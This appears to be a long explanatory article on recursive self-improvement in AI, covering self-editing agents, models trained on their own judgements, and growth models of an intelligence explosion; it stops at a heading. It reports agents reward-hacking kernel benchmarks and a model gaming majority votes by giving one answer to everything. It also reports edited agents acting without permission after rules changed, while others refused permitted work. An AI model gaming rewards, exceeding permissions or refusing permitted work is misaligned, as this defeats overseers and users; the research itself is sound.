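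The test covered 38 combinations of kernel and model. The final version hacked about 12 of them, compared with about 21 for the original and 15 for the engineers' agent. That is a substantial drop from the original, but only about three fewer than the engineers' agent.

In the eight-day run, the engineers' agent made all the rewrites, so the run doesn't show that the improved versions had become better at self-modification. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues started again from the step 47 version and had either that version or the engineers' agent do the editing. Over three runs of 50 steps each, the average score was 0.780 with self-editing and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The self-editing runs approached their final level after about 20 steps and the others after about 40, but the researchers consider the results inconclusive because there were few runs and they varied widely.

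### Does failure feedback direct the changes?

The Darwin Gödel Machine examines a failed task before proposing a change to its code, which suggests that it learns from its mistakes. Rong He tested this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (October 2026). The system picks the failed task at random, so if the failure did not influence the change, the change should fix that task about as often as any other task the parent agent failed.

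In the public logs, 12 of 145 changes (8.3 percent) repaired the task that had prompted them, while about 16 would be expected if the choice of task made no difference. The repair rate for the parent agents' other failures was 11.6 percent. The test had an 89 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one.

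The feedback may still be useful, because the system requests general improvements, and a change that helps equally with all failures would not favour the task that prompted it. For example, three different failures all led to the proposal that the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. But on SWE-bench, a typical change repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

Rong He found that agents editing themselves produced a working agent in 49 percent of attempts on SWE-bench, compared with 33 percent when the initial agent made all the edits. In the second half of the runs, the gap widened to 55 percent against 23 percent. But better agents did not produce larger gains per edit. This fits the Huxley-Gödel finding that a high score is a poor sign of an agent's ability to produce better descendants.

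Small language models that rewrote their own instructions responded more clearly to feedback. When the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B saw a failed question and the correct answer, its new instructions corrected its answer to that question 52 percent of the time and to other failed questions 27 percent of the time. Yet its overall score fell by an average of 19 points, because the new instructions also made 31 percent of its correct answers wrong. Much of the damage came from rewriting the line about the length and format of answers.

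In a second experiment, Rong He prevented the model from editing the instructions on length and format. The average loss on held-out questions then shrank to at most 1 point, although other differences between the experiments may have contributed. When the instructions contained a planted error, a rule to round results to the nearest ten, eight rounds of revision and selection raised held-out accuracy by 13 to 15 points. Without it, the same procedures gained only about half a point, too little to count as an improvement. In these experiments, self-modification helped most when many failures shared a cause that the model could edit.

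### Does safe behaviour survive?

An agent can also become unsafe through a change that improves its score. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks for permission before every protected action. To save costs, an edit makes it store the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. The edited agent passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token. The edited agent keeps acting without permission, while the original, which checks every time, remains safe.

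Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories of such edits, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar open-source system. After the permission rules changed, selection by the old scores kept an unsafe program in use in 22 histories, although the archive in each of those histories contained a correct one. When the researchers rescored the archives under the current rules, none of the selected programs were unsafe on the original tests. On new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 selected programs were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

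The results also depended on which language model made the edits. All 22 failures came from GPT-5.6 Sol. In a related set of histories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to produce programs that failed to carry out permitted work after the change, while Qwen3 Coder's programs remained correct.

Testing only the program that makes the next edit did not ensure that the program in use was safe. In that related set, when the researchers retested only the programs chosen for editing, 22 of the 72 programs in use remained unsafe. When they retested the programs in use, none were unsafe on the original tests, even if the next edit started from an unsafe program.

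A gate can also keep an unsafe program by rejecting every proposed replacement. Most gates keep the current program when no proposal passes, which is reasonable only if that program is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 failed programs and had two language models each propose two repairs for each program. In the 14 cases where both repairs failed, returning to the original program always restored safety, while keeping the current one never did.

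The original version was a safe choice here because the rules had not changed. After a rule change, an older version may fail too. The researchers therefore recommend returning only to a version that passes the current tests, and pausing the system if none does. In their main experiment, systems that tested every change or returned to validated versions still benefited from self-modification. They ended with fully correct programs and reduced running costs by over 43 percent, not counting the cost of the tests.

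A gate that never accepts a harmful change can therefore still leave a harmful program running.

### What people still hold fixed

All the language-model systems above change the code around the model but not its weights. People choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, and in AIDE² they also fix the budget and the rule for accepting rewrites. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher who says that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

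Systems can now revise more of the search process. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) notes that agents that rewrite their own skill files usually follow a fixed improvement procedure, but Hyperagents can edit that procedure. In early experiments, they could also change the rule for choosing parent agents. According to The Decoder, the rules they found worked better than random choice but not as well as rules carefully designed by people.

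*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that goes further within a single research task. The system can revise its search strategy, memory, diagnostic tools and procedures for revising itself, and can undo a revision that doesn't help. The official evaluator and the number of attempts stay fixed.

A fixed evaluator can limit progress, however. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) points out that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything its evaluator can detect. If every version solves all the tests, for instance, the scores don't show which is best. The Cambridge researchers and their collaborators developed a method that changes the evaluators along with the agents. This can keep the tests informative, but scores from different rounds no longer share one standard.

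## Language models trained on their own judgements

A self-improving system can also change a language model's weights, by training the model on answers it has both produced and scored. One round works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model scores them. It may grade each answer, count which final answer occurs most often, or use its own confidence.
3. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.
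4. The trained model starts the next round.

The same model proposes outputs and evaluates them, so training can change how it does both. In this basic form, the scores are used only to select training examples, and the trained model replaces the old one without first having to pass a test.

### The generation-verification gap

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, it is easier to check a solution to an equation than to find it. A model may therefore be able to pick out its better answers even if it can't produce them reliably.

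Suppose a model attempts a question 100 times and gets it right 70 times. It then judges each answer, and its judgements are correct 70 percent of the time for both right and wrong answers. It accepts 49 of the 70 right answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Of the 58 answers it keeps, 84 percent are right, so training on them can improve the model.

Now suppose the judge shares all the generator's mistakes, so it accepts all 100 answers. Its verdicts are again right 70 percent of the time, but filtering leaves the accuracy of the answers at 70 percent. Filtering helps only if the judge accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, and the judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

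*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the gain from such filtering the generation-verification gap. It is the true score J of the answers after filtering or reweighting by the model's own scores, minus J for the original answers. The gap is 14 points in the first example and zero in the second.

For training to improve the model, its answers must vary in quality, its scores must favour the better ones, and the trained model must reproduce the filtered answers closely. If the trained model's true score is within ε of the filtered answers' score, then

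J(new) − J(old) ≥ gap − ε.

With a gap of 14 points and a training error of 3, the model improves by at least 11. But calculating the gap requires the true score, which researchers can measure on mathematics problems with known answers. Without known answers, they can't use the inequality to decide whether to accept a change to the model, because they can't calculate the gap from the model's own scores.

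Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and scored each answer once. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every scoring method, although they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a score. Some medium-sized models had no positive gap when they only labelled answers as correct or incorrect.

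The results were more regular for the relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain still possible. A rise from 70 to 84 percent, for example, is almost half of the largest possible gain. With some scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used in the model's initial training. Most models gained nothing on tasks that mainly required recalling facts, or on problems beyond their reasoning ability.

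Song and colleagues also had models judge one another's answers. The gaps were larger when the judge was stronger and smaller when the generator was stronger. This is a problem for a model that does both jobs, since its answers may become harder to judge as it improves.

When they repeated the loop, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, and larger models didn't keep improving for longer. One possible reason is that a judge may always give the same answer the same verdict. If training makes the model in the first example produce only the 58 accepted answers, the same judge will accept all of them in the next round, including the nine wrong ones, and accuracy will stay at 84 percent. The answers also became less varied over the rounds, which left the judge with less to choose from.

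### Sharpening

A model can't create new information about the world by training only on its own answers. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that such training can still help by making the model's existing knowledge easier to use.

Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent of the time. After A, it is equally likely to continue in either of two ways. After B, it continues in one particular way 90 percent of the time. Greedy decoding, a common method, picks the most likely token at each step, so it starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. But the most likely complete answer starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

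If answers are only two tokens long, it is feasible to compare every possible answer. Long answers are far too numerous for this, and no known method efficiently finds the most likely one in every case. But calculating the probability of an answer the model has already written is easy, so the model can score answers that are hard for it to find.

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers it scores highly. Their theory mainly uses the logarithm of the whole answer's probability as the score. One method samples several answers, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model to produce it directly. Another uses reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of the second method is

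new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/β).

With this score and β = 1, the formula squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If three answers have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, these become 78, 20 and 2 percent. Accuracy rises from 60 to 78 percent if the first answer is right, but falls from 30 to 20 percent if the second is right.

Sharpening therefore helps if the answers the model scores highly tend to be right. Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 answers per question and choosing the one the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often did better than greedy decoding. In Phi-3.5-Mini, which they examined closely, right answers to mathematics problems had noticeably higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training on the chosen answers also improved performance in the smaller set of cases they tried, and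 the trained model didn't need to sample 50 answers per question.

The good answers must also appear in the samples. If the best answer has a probability of one in 1,000, only about 5 percent of batches of 50 samples will contain it. Huang and colleagues prove that methods that learn from fixed samples work only if the original model assigns enough probability to good answers. They also show that reinforcement learning can, in theory, avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring other answers.

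### Self-rewarding and self-correction

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) describes an early example of a loop in which a model scores its own responses and then trains on the results. Any improvement in the model's judgement could therefore carry over to the next round.

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the result, attempts at self-correction could even make the answers worse.

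This is compatible with gains from filtering, because self-correction can change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right and judges its answers correctly 70 percent of the time. It rejects 7 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 27 of the 90 right ones. If it revises all 34 rejected answers and half of the revisions are right, it ends up with 63 + 17 = 80 right answers, 10 fewer than before. Filtering instead leaves 66 accepted answers to train on, of which 63, or 95 percent, are right.

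According to Chen and colleagues, almost every new self-correction system in their survey uses an outside signal, such as the result of running code. Unaided self-correction still has some value when the model checks explicit requirements. In a study of nine models translating literature, unaided revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

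### Training on majority votes

For questions with a short final answer, a model can avoid grading its own answers. It attempts each question several times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the attempts that gave it.

If a model gives the right answer on 60 percent of attempts and the same wrong answer on the rest, a majority vote among nine attempts is right 73 percent of the time. If the model is right on only 40 percent of attempts, the vote is right 27 percent of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that rewarding the most likely answer eventually drives its probability to 1, whether or not it is right.

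Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of 100 questions and gives its preferred answer 60 percent of the time. If the preferred answer is right on 70 questions, the model's initial accuracy is (70 × 60 + 30 × 40)/100 = 54 percent. Once it always gives the preferred answer, its accuracy rises to 70 percent, although it now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time.

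Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared majority-vote training with reinforcement learning on true answers, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. On two sets of problems, the two methods performed about equally well. The votes also became more accurate at first, so the model gave itself better feedback in later rounds.

On DAPO, a harder set of problems, performance peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which makes the vote unanimous and earns every attempt the full reward. This is an example of proxy drift, because the estimated score is at its maximum while the true score falls. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the collapse comes sooner on hard problems because it is much easier to agree on an answer to them than to solve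 them.

They tested three ways to prevent it:

- **Stopping early.** Performance on several test sets peaked at about the same time. Checking the model against the true answers to 1 percent of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted on all the answers before training, and these labels then stayed the same. Training was much more stable and the results were about as good as with continually updated votes.
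- **Choosing easier problems.** Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. The model kept improving over three passes through them, and came close to the performance of training on true answers for the whole set.

The fixed labels may contain as many mistakes as the first round of votes. But a model that gives the same answer to every question no longer gets a high score, because its answers can't change the labels. This is a reason to keep the evaluator fixed, although the system then can't benefit from better votes. Early stopping helps for a different reason, since it uses outside information about the true score.

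The researchers also trained the model on the 30 problems from one contest, AIME 2024, using only its own votes. For nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer on each attempt, but the answers differed between problems and its accuracy did not collapse. The researchers suspect that the model quickly settled on these 30 answers, after which every attempt earned the same reward and training had nothing left to reinforce. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the model's votes differ, so training continues to push it toward agreement.

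Other models have been less stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority votes and a reward for confidence, which is highest when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. During long training, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable, and only with majority votes on mathematics problems. With the confidence reward, even this model collapsed after about 200 steps. Success with one specialised mathematics model is therefore weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

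The two rewards also harm models in different ways. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after their mathematics training collapsed. Models trained on majority votes performed about as well as before on the other tasks. They had learned to insert an agreed wrong answer at the end, but their reasoning before it was largely intact. Confidence rewards affected performance on the other tasks more. They also changed how the model wrote, concentrating its probability on a very small set of tokens.

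The votes can also become less accurate when a system makes its own problems harder. In R-Zero, a 2025 system, one copy of a model writes problems and another learns to solve them, using majority votes as labels. As the problems became harder over successive rounds, the labels became less accurate. The system needs hard problems to keep learning, but its evaluator is least reliable on them.

Researchers still disagree about when training without correct answers works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). Some reported gains may have causes other than the model's judgements. For example, the test problems may already have been in the model's original training data, and some experiments have found gains even from rewards unrelated to the correct answer. A rising test score alone doesn't show that the model learned from its own judgements.

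### MASS

Majority votes don't work for tasks such as writing a research paper, where no two results are the same. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, describe a method for such tasks called MASS. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the work, judges the results and decides how to organise the next attempt. Each cycle has three stages:

1. For each training task, the model writes a plan that divides the work among several copies of itself. It carries out the plan, compares the result with its best so far, and revises the plan.
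2. It runs the best plan 18 times, compares the results in pairs and keeps the top 15 for training.
3. It trains on the records of these runs, without the plan in the main prompt, so that it learns to organise the work unprompted.

The researchers ran two cycles on eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. They then tested the trained model on three further tasks and six public benchmarks. Two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared its work on the three tasks with the original model's. The training did not use their judgements.

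The outside models chose the trained model's work in 53.9 percent of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9 percent after two. Win rates after the first cycle were uneven across the three tasks, at 48, 45 and 68 percent. The second cycle produced the larger gain, but three tasks and two cycles are too few to establish a trend.

On the public benchmarks, the results after two cycles were as follows, with the standard deviation across repeated trials:

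| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (% solved) | 28.8 ± 1.5 | 31.7 ± 2.0 |
| MLR-Bench (score out of 10) | 1.58 ± 0.38 | 2.40 ± 0.28 |
| AstaBench (share of requirements met) | 0.053 ± 0.002 | 0.067 ± 0.017 |
| DSBench (0 = baseline, 1 = best human) | 0.473 ± 0.029 | 0.482 ± 0.025 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (% solved) | 37.5 ± 2.2 | 35.2 ± 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (% solved) | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 61.1 ± 0.6 |

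The first four benchmarks test research and data analysis. The main result that Lee and colleagues report is that the score per output token rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on these benchmarks. This ratio measures efficiency as well as quality. On DSBench, the score itself rose by only 2 percent, so most of the gain came from shorter outputs. Scores fell slightly on the last two benchmarks, which test programming and command-line work.

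The largest rise in score, on MLR-Bench, came from finishing more papers. The original model delivered 31 of 60 papers and the trained model delivered 50, with each missing paper scored zero. The average score among delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88. The extra papers may have been on harder topics, so the lower average doesn't prove that quality declined, but it gives no evidence that quality improved. On AstaBench, the trained model also finished more reports, with a lower average score among them.

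On MLR-Bench, a test on the averages of the five trials finds a significant improvement (p = 0.005), but a test that counts how many of the 12 tasks improved does not (p = 0.23). Lee and colleagues conclude that the data don't establish a consistent gain across research tasks.

MASS also seems to have taught the model to use an ability it already had. When given a task without a plan, the original model delegated work to copies of itself in 1 of 110 runs, while the trained model did so in 87. After the first cycle, the trained model won 62.4 percent of comparisons with the original on 11 tasks. When the researchers told both models to organise a team, the trained model's win rate fell to 53.5 percent. Much of the first-cycle gain therefore came from the trained model organising a team without being told to, which the original model could also do when asked. This resembles sharpening.

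The model improved as an evaluator, although it trained only on examples of doing tasks. Its verdicts matched those of the outside models 73 percent of the time at first, 91 percent after one cycle and 93 percent after two. The outside models could share some of its mistakes, so this agreement doesn't prove that its verdicts were correct.

It also became better at planning. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out both its own plans and the first-cycle model's. The first-cycle model's plans won 64 percent of the comparisons. Since the same model carried out both sets, this is evidence that training had improved the proposer as well.

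### The generator-verifier-updater condition

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a general condition under which one round of training should raise the true score. It divides the training loop into a generator that produces answers, a verifier that scores them and an updater that changes the weights.

Let g be the gradient of J, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the true score fastest. The actual update has a component along g, with strength ρ, plus random noise from the generator and the verifier. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of each is the squared length of g divided by the average squared size of that noise. If η is the step size and L is a limit on how sharply the slope of J can change, the expected true score rises whenever

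ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + 1/SNR_generator + 1/SNR_verifier).

The left side is progress in the correct direction, and the right side is the possible harm from overshooting, which grows with the step size and the noise.

Suppose ρ = 0.5, ηL = 0.08 and both signal-to-noise ratios are 0.1. The right side is 0.04 × (0.25 + 10 + 10) = 0.81, so the condition fails. With a noiseless verifier, the right side falls to 0.04 × (0.25 + 10) = 0.41 and the condition holds. Halving the step size with the original verifier also reduces the right side to about 0.41. Small steps make improvement easier to guarantee, as in conservative policy iteration.

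Chojecki recommends strengthening the verifier instead of the generator because the verifier is often easier to improve, for instance by adding more judges or running the code that a model writes. The condition itself treats noise in the two alike, as Chojecki acknowledges.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model may improve even when the condition fails. It also assumes that the two kinds of noise are unrelated and that the update has no significant bias, meaning a systematic push in some other direction. A model that judges itself can easily violate both assumptions. If it has learned a wrong formula, it may use the formula in its answers and then judge those answers correct, and scoring more answers won't average the error away. If the resulting bias points directly against g and is larger than ρ times g, the expected score falls no matter how small the step is.

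Chojecki applies the condition to self-judging models by assuming that their scores tend to favour better answers but are as noisy as the answers themselves. He calls the resulting difficulty the "hallucination barrier" and offers it as an explanation for failed self-correction. But this leaves out models that consistently approve the same mistake, and the majority-vote experiments show that a self-generated reward can be very consistent while performance collapses.

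The condition remains largely untested. Chojecki shows how existing methods fit the framework and proposes a way to estimate the rate of improvement from scores before and after training, but the paper's list of contributions includes no experiment. A direct test would have to measure ρ and both kinds of noise during training, then check whether they predict which updates help. Measuring ρ requires the gradient of the true score, which is unavailable for the tasks where self-judgement would be most useful.

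### Which evaluators work best

Chen and colleagues order evaluators by how far a system can rely on them, starting with the strongest:

| Evaluator | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checkers | A program that verifies each step of a proof | A theorem that doesn't express what people meant |
| Execution | Running code against tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Learned judges | A reward model, or a language model that grades answers | Convincing mistakes |
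| Internal signals | A model's confidence in its own answer | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |

Majority voting belongs in the last row, since every vote comes from the model itself. Chen and colleagues observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. Systems have done best in mathematics and programming, where they can check answers, and worse where they can't. The survey also links weak evaluators to typical failures, such as models reinforcing their own mistakes or giving less and less varied answers.

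This pattern is qualitative. The systems in the survey differ in their models, tasks and amounts of computing as well as in their evaluators. Formal checkers are available mainly for well-defined problems, and those problems may suit self-improvement for other reasons. The survey sorted papers using automatic rules that one person corrected, and it covers only published work.

The order may not always hold, since a careful learned judge could be more useful than a test suite with only two easy tests. Song and colleagues provide more controlled evidence for part of the pattern, because they kept the generator the same and changed only the judge. Stronger judges produced larger gains, but all of them were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how they compare with formal checkers or tests.

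## Whether improvements compound

Even if an evaluator correctly identifies every real improvement, a system can keep improving forever while its total progress stays limited. For example, gains of 10 points, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. Gains must eventually shrink whenever the true score has a maximum, such as 100 percent of tasks solved.

Shrinking gains can also add up to any total, given enough rounds. If the nth gain is 10/n points (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2 and so on), the total has no upper limit, but it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 100 points.

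People who expect self-improvement to compound argue that each improvement helps the system make the next, so progress speeds up. A gate that correctly accepts or rejects changes can't ensure this, because it doesn't affect how quickly good proposals arrive.

### The returns threshold

Economists have a standard way to describe such feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones and applies it to AI. Its lead author works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

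In this model, A stands for algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same level of capability with half the computing power, A doubles. By one simple measure, the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. With a fixed number of researchers and constant returns, the model becomes

progress per year = c × Aʳ,

where c is a constant and r is the returns exponent. A 1 percent rise in A raises yearly progress by about r percent. The table shows how long A takes to double if it starts out growing at 10 percent a year:

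| Returns exponent (r) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |

When r = 0.5, the amount of progress per year still rises, but more slowly than A itself, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When r = 1, A grows at a constant percentage rate. When r = 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A would become infinite after 20 years. A cannot actually become infinite, so r would have to fall before then.

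Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. They call the less extreme condition, an exponent above 1, *self-sustaining acceleration*. Under this condition, the percentage growth rate rises even if outside inputs, such as the number of researchers and chips, stay the same.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, studies put the exponent well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 if researchers get no help from AI.

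AI adds a second feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its two steps, and it adds to the direct effect of A. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.8 percent, and a 1 percent rise in capabilities raises algorithmic progress by 0.5 percent. The total exponent is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below the threshold. If the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the total becomes 1.04 and growth speeds up.

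### Arguments for an explosion

Good's 1965 argument begins with a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that one may not follow, because each improvement could make the next one harder to find. For example, each machine in a series could design a better successor while the gains shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

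In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rules out diminishing gains with a premise, the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the one before, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as capable as the original. If the gains instead shrink by a tenth each generation, from 10 percent to 9 percent to 8.1 percent, no successor is more than 2.7 times as capable as the original.

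In support of the thesis, Chalmers observed that fairly small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they can design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while most people design nothing as important. Chalmers accepted that intelligence may have limits but saw little reason to think that people are close to them.

He also described an explosion based on speed alone. Suppose the designers of computer chips are programs that run on those chips, and each doubling in speed takes two years of their thinking time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. All the doublings would fit within four years.

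In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed the question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more a system improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. He drew part of his evidence from human evolution. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and evolved within a few million years, yet people can do vastly more. Yudkowsky inferred that the returns on better brains did not fall steeply over that range. He did not claim to have measured the returns on self-improvement, and called for formal models that researchers could test against the historical record.

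Good and Chalmers both assume that the machine, or someone else, can recognise a better design. This is especially hard when the system being designed will design others, because its value depends on the successors it will produce. In the Huxley-Gödel experiments, a coding agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would become.

Yudkowsky's evolutionary evidence doesn't settle this either. Survival and reproduction determined which brain mutations spread among early humans, and no brain could change that criterion. Evolution may show that many improvements to a brain were available, but not that a mind could have identified them by its own judgement.

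### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also points to fields such as computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

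A supporter can answer that better chips don't make human researchers more numerous or more capable. If better AI supplies more research effort, the effort grows along with the difficulty. The growth model includes both effects, so the disagreement is about their size, and the semiconductor figures measure only the growth in difficulty.

The evidence from chess also depends on the scale. Under the usual rating system, a lead of 400 points gives a player odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points gives odds of about 100 to 1. Linear growth in the rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither the rating nor the odds measure how much a better chess program would help to design the next one.

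Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks doesn't depend on the scale. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training needs 55% of the original computing power, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if the process needed no computing power at all, the factor could not exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the unimproved part uses most of the computing power.

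A part that can be improved may also be close to its limit. If a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. In the chip-design example, manufacturing could set the limit. If it takes three months however fast the designers think, the time per doubling can shrink toward three months but not below it.

Research may also have to wait for human judgement, data, or computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 percent. If ideas have to be tested before they are useful, a system that produces them ten times as fast may only add to the number waiting to be tested.

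Developers could relieve some of these shortages by spending revenue from more capable AI on chips and data. This adds another feedback loop, but a slower one, because companies have to sell the products and build the data centres.

Thorstad's evidence comes largely from fields where people can recognise improvements using clear measures, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the strength of a chess program. If improvements to AI are harder to measure, returns could diminish faster than they did in those fields.

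### When improvements become harder to recognise

We can add recognition to the growth model by multiplying yearly progress by the share of real improvements that the gate accepts. If the gate always rejects half of them, every doubling takes twice as long, but the returns exponent stays the same, so progress still speeds up if the exponent is above 1.

A share that falls as the system advances does more damage. If the accepted share drops by 13 percent each time A doubles, the exponent falls by 0.2. An exponent of 1.1 would then become 0.9, and the process would slow down instead of speeding up.

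There is some evidence that gains from self-improvement decline as a system gets stronger. Song and colleagues found that models gained less from judging answers when the model generating them was stronger, and in one example by Cai and colleagues, halving the distance to a perfect score meant that validation took up to 16 times the resources. But Song and colleagues also found larger gains with stronger judges, so a system that improves at judging could offset the decline.

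All this assumes that the gate errs only by rejecting good changes. If it also accepts harmful ones, the estimated score may rise faster and faster while the true score falls. A growth model fitted to the estimated score would then describe the estimate's accelerating drift away from the true score.

Testing also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole development process, including the delay before a gain in capability speeds up research and the possibility that only part of the gain survives evaluation, training and deployment. If each cycle makes a system 20 percent better, monthly cycles make it almost nine times as good in a year, while quarterly cycles make it about twice as good. Developers can therefore speed up progress by testing less, but they will accept more bad changes.

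Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research that takes few resources to check. It is easy to measure whether a change makes a model run faster, for instance, but testing whether a new architecture is better takes far more resources. AI could therefore get rapidly better at optimising algorithms without a similar acceleration in the broader abilities that matter to the economy.

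### Is the feedback strong enough?

Evidence that improvements compound in self-rewriting agents is limited. Hyperagents that had evolved on other tasks became better at producing improved agents for a new task, but AIDE² did about equally well whether its improved agent or the engineers' agent made the edits.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the feedback for AI development as a whole. They multiply three quantities:

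- how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises

AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each gain in capability improves AI research enough to produce a larger further gain. Researchers have tested for this using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to reach the threshold. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

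An increase of 9 percent when the threshold is 15 percent corresponds to a product of roughly 0.6. In this model, feedback of that strength can still make progress much faster. Suppose growth in outside inputs alone would raise algorithmic efficiency by 10 percent a year. The resulting gains in AI would add another 6 percentage points, those would add 3.6, and so on, for a long-run total of 25 percent a year. If the outside inputs stopped growing, progress would slow.

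The estimate is uncertain enough that the feedback might already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of yearly progress across the whole process of developing a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold. With everything else unchanged, using the higher figure instead of the lower one would raise the first quantity in the product by about 80 percent, which is more than the 67 percent increase needed to go from 9 to 15 percent.

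The 9 percent figure also relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be too high. In an earlier METR trial, run between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. They judged the new data unreliable, partly because many developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who expected the largest benefit may have stayed away, which would make the measured speed-up too low.

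In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even these figures.

### Anthropic's measurements

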